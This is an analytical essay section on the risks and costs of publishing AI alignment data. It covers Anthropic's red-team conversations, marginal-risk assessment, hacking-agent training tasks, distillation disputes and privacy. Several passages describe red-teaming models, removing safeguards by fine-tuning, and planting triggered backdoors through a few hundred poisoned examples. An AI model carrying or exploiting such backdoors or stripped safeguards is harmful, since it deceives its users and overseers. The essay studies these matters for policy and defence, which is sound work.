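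A developer can also do harm by misreading the data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked about 4,200 of the replies that Anthropic's dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. The model refused or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8 percent of them. Another 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question. The other 43.7 percent were harmful, and were marked as more harmless only because the alternative was worse.

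A reward model can still learn from such pairs. But a common recipe begins by fine-tuning on the preferred replies, which would teach a model to imitate the harmful ones. Developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, and that training on the dataset can make a model more needlessly cautious about some groups than others. They sorted the replies themselves, and other people might have sorted them differently. Still, outsiders could check the data only because Anthropic had published it.

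### Anthropic's decision to release attack conversations

Later in 2022, Anthropic had to decide whether to publish a dataset that looked more dangerous. It had paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers from its models, a practice called red teaming. This produced 38,961 conversations, each with the worker's rating of how well the attack had worked (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*).

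Their main argument for release was that other researchers could use the conversations to study attacks and to build software that detects harmful text. Few of them could afford to collect their own. Paying the workers had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that. A similar public dataset, with about 5,000 conversations, had already proved useful.

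On the other side, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that someone could use the data to train a harmful model on purpose. Publishing the data might also reveal weaknesses in products already in use, upset people who read it, or bring Anthropic bad publicity. They mentioned GPT-4chan, which an independent developer had trained in June 2022 on posts from an online forum known for racism. That example supports both sides, because it shows how easily one person can make a harmful model from public text, but also that such text was available without Anthropic's help.

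Anthropic published the conversations after removing what looked like personal information. It withheld the model that scored how harmless each reply was, which someone could have used to train a harmful assistant. Withholding it offered little protection, since anyone could train a similar model on the comparisons Anthropic released.

Before deciding whether to release the data, Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three companies that had deployed language models, who generally favoured release. They still felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. Their list of pros and cons was unusually frank, but they didn't estimate how much more harm people could do with the data than without it.

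### The marginal risk test

The marginal risk test, from Kapoor and colleagues, is a six-step way to estimate that added harm. They wrote it for model weights and worked through two examples, one of which was using open models to find software flaws.

| Step | What to establish | Their answer for finding software flaws in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state might search for flaws to exploit |
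| 2. Existing risk | How serious the threat is without the release | Attackers already had automated tools for this |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the damage | Several layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | Evidence that the release adds to the harm | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models |
| 5. New defences | How easily defenders can adapt | They can use the same models to check their own software |
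| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to tools, and better models don't upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues judged this risk low. They judged the risk considerable in their other example, sexual images of real people made without consent. Such images existed before, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts to produce them, and there were documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps.

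The answer for software flaws is out of date. Models have become far better at hacking since 2024, so the assumption in the last row may no longer hold. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was already available. Even a good comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The framework therefore recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

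The test also works less well when many groups publish one after another, because each can say that its release adds little to the previous one. If ten releases each raised the number of successful attacks by 5 percent, each would look minor, but together they would raise it by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A regulator would need to look at the combined increase as well as each release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't be used to weigh harms against benefits and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

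### Preference data, instructions and general recipes

Publishing ordinary preference data seems to add little risk. Suppose a dishonest letting agency wants an assistant that talks tenants out of their rights. It could download an open-weight model and tell it to do so. If the model refused, the agency could retrain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer are enough to undo most safeguards. Public preference data would save the agency little work, and tenants' best defences, such as housing law and advice services, would be the same whether or not the data were published.

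Publishing a model's answer spreads any accurate hazardous details in it, however the answer is labelled. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked about weapons and drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure they knew enough to judge the answers. Experts should therefore check such conversations before anyone releases them.

Labelling instructions could also help an attacker by revealing exactly where a developer draws the line between what its model answers and what it refuses. But OpenAI and Anthropic already publish much of this in their behaviour documents, and users can find out more by trial and error. Companies that host their own models can also watch for abuse and block accounts. The added risk is probably small for general rules and larger for rubrics with worked examples of hazardous answers, though this is a judgement from the steps of the test, as there seems to be no direct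 evidence. A developer could publish the rules and withhold those examples.

The misuse risk from recipes for general skills is harder to assess. A criminal has little reason to build a model like Marin Snowball from scratch when stronger open-weight models are free to download, but people can also apply a recipe to those stronger models. The OpenThoughts-Agent data nearly doubled a Qwen model's average score on agent tasks, and an agent that works better at a command line is more useful to thieves as well as programmers. Assessing a recipe therefore means comparing the best available open-weight model before and after someone applies it. The cost of training offers some protection at the largest scale, though it would do little to stop a government.

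### Tasks for hacking agents

Publishing hacking tasks carries the clearest marginal risk, because it gives open developers training data they lacked. Many of these tasks come from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately weak programs to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) identifies a shortage of good training data as the most important limit on open hacking agents. Organisers often publish puzzles from past contests without working copies of the programs, so agents can't practise on them.

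*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes how to train agents on capture-the-flag contests. The researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that the approach lowers the technical barrier to training a powerful hacking agent. The trained models performed comparably to leading proprietary systems of the time. The researchers argue that open work, with thoughtful safeguards, is still essential because developers can use the same agents to find and fix flaws in their own software.

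Publication can also help defenders, who can inspect and change their own systems in ways that attackers can't. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed, and an organisation with no security staff won't benefit from an agent it doesn't know how to use. Publication helps defenders most when they can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

Researchers also publish hacking tasks as tests. *HackWorld* (2025) measured how well agents could exploit flaws in websites, and the best agent solved 11.1 percent of the tasks, a figure now out of date. The paper gives as one reason for public release that the tasks run in sealed containers and don't target real websites. These precautions make the test safe to run, but a test with an automatic grader can usually also be used to train a model, and the containers don't limit what the model does with its skills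 afterwards.

Most outsiders would lose little if these tasks were withheld. A housing charity that wants to change how a model talks to tenants has no use for them, and security researchers could get them on request. But secrecy may not work for long. *Cyber-Zero* made up for the missing programs by using software to write realistic records of hacking attempts without running anything, and those records were good enough to train on.

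### Tampering with shared datasets

Publishing a dataset can also put the people who train on it at risk. An attacker who adds examples to it can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so the model passes them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they planted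 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, which is more relevant to people who share alignment data. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and its general abilities hardly changed.

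These experiments don't show that an attacker could do this to a finished product. In one of them, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and earlier research on that question is inconclusive. More complicated misbehaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously only in certain situations, might take more examples.

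How easily an attacker can plant examples in a dataset depends on who can add to it, which is separate from who can read it. Anyone could write for OpenAssistant, and outsiders can contribute tasks to Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, so an attacker could have tried to contribute to either. Anthropic's comparisons are public, but strangers can't edit the original. An attacker could also reach a private dataset by getting work with a company's labelling contractors, although researchers know less about how feasible that is. Reuse makes the problem worse, since any of the datasets behind Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, for example, could have passed on planted examples.

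Public datasets have an advantage in detection. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to act first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. With a public dataset, anyone can be that defender. If a dataset has N examples, of which k are planted, the chance that someone who reads n of them at random will see at least one planted example is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

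If 250 examples are planted in a fine-tuning set of one million, someone who reads 1,000 examples at random has a 22 percent chance of coming across at least one of them. Reading 12,000 raises the chance to 95 percent, and a group of volunteers could read that many. If 250 documents were planted in a pretraining collection of 500 million, reading 12,000 would give only a 0.6 percent chance, so defenders need software to do most of the searching.

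A reader also has to recognise a planted example. A detailed answer to a harmful request would stand out, but the lists of numbers in the subliminal learning experiments looked harmless. Openness has at least exposed some serious problems. Chehbouni and colleagues recall that LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images and captions, went offline after a researcher discovered child sexual abuse material in it. By then, others had been able to download it and train models on it.

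### A published recipe that makes models safer

Some recipes make misuse harder. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to build an open-weight model that would stay safe even after someone tried to retrain it. Most safeguards come from post-training, which tends to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. They tried to stop the model from learning it at all, by filtering the pretraining text in two steps:

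1. Software looks in each document for terms linked to dangerous biology. More than 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those that seem to be about the hazardous topics.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second step and removed everything the word search had flagged. The whole filtering process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost under $6,000 at the price Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

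They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology chosen as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and showed no loss of other abilities. These models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

Publication matters here because other developers of open-weight models can copy the method. Several leading companies had said they filter hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the results. O'Brien's team released its own code, data and models. It also reported that training on deliberately false biology did not clearly improve on filtering alone.

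The method has important limits. The models were small and had no instruction training, and the researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A filtered model could still use hazardous information that a person or a search tool gave it. An additional safeguard helped with this, but no combination the researchers tested held up when a model was both retrained and given hazardous information.

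Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers have removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs specific facts to help with a biological weapon, but no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a bad request. A filter like theirs would therefore do nothing about the letting agency's dishonest assistant.

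They also admit that 10,000 steps isn't much, because an attacker who can run that many can probably run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data to retrain on. The biology documents they used for their own attacks belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, even though its contents are fairly harmless, and researchers have to apply for access to the documents. If a group publicly released a truly hazardous set, it would remove much of the filter's protection.

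## What does publication cost developers, workers and users?

Publication hurts a developer most when its data gives it an advantage over rivals. Companies that sell access to their models therefore publish little, while Nvidia, non-profits and governments publish more. The main harm to users and labellers is lost privacy, though secrecy protects them less than it might seem. Partial release can avoid many of these harms, but some forms of it also spread much less influence.

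### Why a company keeps its data secret

Suppose a company spends $10 million on preference data that is worth $14 million to it if kept secret, but only $6 million if rivals can use it too. The company gains $4 million by keeping the data secret and loses $4 million by publishing it, even though five rivals might each gain $6 million from publication.

Once the data exists, publishing pays only if

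B > E − S,

where E is the data's value to the company while secret, S is its value after publication, and B is any other benefit of publishing, such as goodwill or outsiders' improvements. In this example, B would have to exceed $8 million. A law that forced the company to publish could also backfire. Unless B was more than $4 million, the company would do better not to collect the data at all.

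For Nvidia, E − S is probably small, because it mainly sells chips. It said it released HelpSteer2 because older open datasets had become less useful and companies couldn't safely use those containing GPT-4's judgments. It has said less about its commercial reasons, but they probably include selling more chips. The Decoder reports that the recipes for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni come as code for Nvidia's own training software, Megatron-Bridge and NeMo-RL. Groups that follow them are likely to need Nvidia's chips. Meta benefited from PyTorch in a similar way. Publishing is a large part of what a non-profit such as Ai2 exists to do.

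Bai and colleagues thought AI as a whole could become less safe if commercial incentives made alignment part of a company's "moat", meaning whatever keeps competitors out. For example, a company that found a better way to train models to respond to suicidal users would have a reason to keep it from rivals, whose users would go on getting worse replies.

Keeping alignment data separate from commercial data, as they proposed, is harder now because agents learn when to stop and ask from the same tasks that make them useful. It may still be possible for some safety data, such as Tülu 3's, which had little effect on most of the model's other scores. Publishing examples like these would make rivals' models safer without making them much more capable. Companies would still lose some of their advantage, since business customers will pay for a model that behaves well.

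### Terms against competing models

Developers also try to stop others from querying their models to recreate their data. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless it gives permission, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation. But companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* notes that they may let outsiders do so for products that don't compete.

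These terms make some open datasets risky to use. Wang and colleagues warned that companies training on data such as UltraFeedback faced legal risks because GPT-4 had supplied the judgments. They designed HelpSteer2 to avoid the problem:

1. They took over 95 percent of the prompts from ShareGPT but kept only what the users had written, and threw away ChatGPT's replies.
2. Where a conversation had several turns, Nvidia's own model wrote new replies to fill the gaps.
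3. They collected two new answers to each prompt. Nvidia's models wrote 86.2 percent of these answers, the open-weight model Mixtral 7.9 percent, and people 5.9 percent.
4. Human labellers scored the answers.

Nvidia had trained its own models only on data with permissive licences, so those models could not introduce any licence restrictions. The method works, but a small group could hardly afford 1,000 labellers. It also doesn't settle whether ShareGPT's users had consented. Wang and colleagues describe them as sharing voluntarily, whereas Ai2 excluded ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training. Ai2's view seems fairer, since someone who posts a conversation for friends hasn't agreed to let Nvidia use it.

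### The distillation disputes

The dispute over outputs became international in 2026. On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using disguised methods to evade OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Mahmood's testimony to Congress (2026).

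Some of the DeepSeek requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, acting as a reward model. Others asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's abilities to train models with different values, which suggests that distillation doesn't necessarily pass on the teacher model's values.

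The early figure for DeepSeek was only about a sixth of the number of prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning set. Later figures were much larger. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July, and DeepSeek to 12 million in two weeks of July.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy, while accepting that it is generally a legitimate technique. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in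 September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory doesn't explain the discrepancy.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It described distillation as common practice, including among American companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to a new architecture. The charge of a double standard has some support. Elon Musk told a US court that distillation was "standard practice" (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate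 early training data for Inkling. Thorbecke also finds it ironic that companies that trained on other people's writing now object to others training on theirs.

It's unclear how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the companies called it one factor among several. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any one laboratory. Perhaps the best evidence is the effect of better safeguards, which made access harder. Sources told Reuters that the safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot, which turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI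 model development*. These sources were anonymous but had little obvious reason to exaggerate the companies' dependence.

The US government has threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. In April the White House promised in a memo to share information with companies and explore ways to hold foreign developers accountable, and a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions. But by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, recommended penalising illicit extraction and found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The rule that took effect on 19 November restricts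 Chinese companies' use of overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such limits mostly affect pretraining, whereas measures against distillation affect post-training sooner (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

Those measures could also hurt people who make open datasets. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills, and a university building a successor to UltraFeedback would send roughly the same thing. The US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so a researcher flagged by mistake might unknowingly publish thousands of degraded answers. The restrictions may hurt the outsiders who pose the least commercial threat most, because large companies can switch between accounts and suppliers, while a non-profit that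 obeys the terms can't.

Not all large American companies want strict limits. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 others signed a letter opposing premature restrictions on open-weight models and describing distillation as a widely used technique (Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*, a reprint of a CNBC story).

### Users' conversations

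A company can't safely publish its users' conversations just by removing names, because other details can identify people. A tenant might mention a street, a three-legged dog and the date of an eviction, and the landlord would know who it was. A filter that catches 95 percent of the conversations with personal details, and removes 30,000, would still leave about 1,600 in the dataset, and nobody can recall them once other people have downloaded it.

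HelpSteer2's labellers had instructions to skip any example that contained a name, address or phone number. This is a sensible second check, but it happens only after a stranger has read the message.

Secret data can violate privacy too. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies, and that DeepSeek did something similar. Some of the exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and companies. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. Efforts to stop distillation can also intrude on users. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic withdrew hidden code that tracked Claude Code users' locations after critics called it an invasion of privacy. So users have little reason to assume that a company's refusal to publish keeps their conversations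 private.

### The people who label

Publishing each labeller's judgments preserves their disagreements but can make labellers identifiable. PRISM averaged only 20 participants per country of birth, and most countries had fewer because the British and American samples were large. Someone who knew that a colleague from a small country had taken part could perhaps identify that colleague's profile and read their conversations about abortion or religion. PRISM's terms forbid this, but anyone who tried would be hard to catch.

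This is a good reason to remove or blur personal details, but not to withhold labelling instructions, pay rates or working conditions, which don't identify anyone. Confidentiality can also harm labellers. Workers risked their jobs to reveal xAI's rules for its tutors.

Publishing data can spare workers some distressing labelling. Every group that reuses Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, for example, can avoid asking new workers to produce and read the same kind of material. But the original workers usually get nothing more when others reuse their work, and free data may reduce paid labelling in future. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, argues for sharing the value of reused data with the people it came from, especially marginalised groups, but sharing it this way requires a record of who contributed what.

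### Copyright and published tests

Alignment data can contain other people's writing, because users paste in news articles and ask for summaries, and task designers borrow questions from textbooks and forums. Training on such text already carries legal risk in some countries. Publishing the dataset also distributes the text and makes the copying easy to find. A newspaper can search an open dataset for its articles, but it has to ask or sue to learn what is in a secret one. An open developer may therefore face more legal trouble than a secretive one that used the same material.

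One response is to keep better records. OpenWALDO (2026), a community project sponsored by the software company CIQ, is building a shared collection of training data that records each item's source and licence. Developers could use the collection as a base and add their own private data. The project launched only in August and has not yet shown that models trained on its data perform well.

Publishing graders and tests raises a different problem, because developers can train models towards whatever the graders reward. If a public rubric gives a point for mentioning the notice period, a model may learn to mention it in every reply to a tenant, even when the tenant asked about a broken boiler.

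A developer can get a misleading score even without training on a public test. OpenAI's tests for its Model Spec have 596 prompts. For a model that passes 87 percent of the time, the standard error of the score is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 596) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions, chance affects each one separately, and the developer reports only the best. On average that version will score about 2.6 points above its true level, more than the 2-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking on the same tests.

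The usual solution is to publish the rules and some sample questions, and to keep the other questions private and up to date. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the private questions, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to hold them.

### Partial release and who could pay for it

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

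| Form of release | Working example | Costs it reduces most | Influence it still spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Anthropic released its harmlessness comparisons after its helpfulness ones | Loss of advantage over rivals | Criticism of recent rules, and some help with building |
| Access for vetted researchers | Researchers apply for the biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks | Misuse and loss of privacy | Outside checks by a small group |
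| Consented donation of conversations | Visitors to the French government's compar:IA website | Loss of privacy | A say in which subjects and languages the data covers, and help with building |
| Public or charitable funding | compar:IA again, and Ai2's data for Tülu 3 | Loss of advantage over rivals | Help with building, and influence over standards |

A developer loses less by publishing late because E, the value of keeping the data secret, falls as the data ages. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, so data published a year late would be about two generations old. By then the human comparisons would also have lost much of their value to outsiders, but prompts and labelling instructions stay useful longer. No leading company seems to have committed to releasing alignment data after a fixed delay. Anthropic's example is modest, since it had only finished one part of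 the data sooner. At launch, IFM gave no release date for the K2 Horizon data it had promised.

Limiting access to vetted researchers suits data that is too private or dangerous to publish. A university could check whether a company's labellers had followed its instructions without releasing anyone's conversations. But if the company chooses the researchers, it can turn away its critics, and even an independent gatekeeper will tend to favour established institutions over, say, a housing charity. Also, researchers who can only inspect the data can't use it to build a different model.

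With donated conversations, people can agree to publication before they type anything. The housing charity could ask its tenants for permission, remove identifying details, and let them withdraw before each release. Donors are unlikely to be typical, though. OpenAssistant's volunteers were mostly young and male. Providers' terms also remain a problem, because users can donate their own questions but not the right to train on a company's replies, as the limits on compar:IA's data show. A public project could copy Nvidia's solution by keeping the donated questions and having a model with a permissive licence write new answers.

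Funding from governments or charities addresses the commercial problem most directly because the funder has no commercial advantage to lose. At Lambert's price for a small contract, two rounds of human comparisons a year would cost about $1 million, before staff and computing. A government could afford that, and could make publication and protections for labellers conditions of the contract. It could also fund the kind of data trusts and stewards that Tarkowski recommends, which would manage access on behalf of the people who supplied the data. But large companies would use the results too, and a public dataset would not show how they had trained their own models.

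Labelling instructions and rubrics are the material that developers can publish with the least harm. They contain no user conversations, they needn't identify any workers, and the developer usually owns the text. The developer could still lose some of its advantage over competitors, but a delay of six months or a year would reduce that loss. Publication could also make gaming easier, which private test questions would limit. The developer could leave out the few worked examples that might be too hazardous. Instructions alone won't let anyone build a competing model, but they would show a tenant or a journalist which answers a company had recently chosen to reward.
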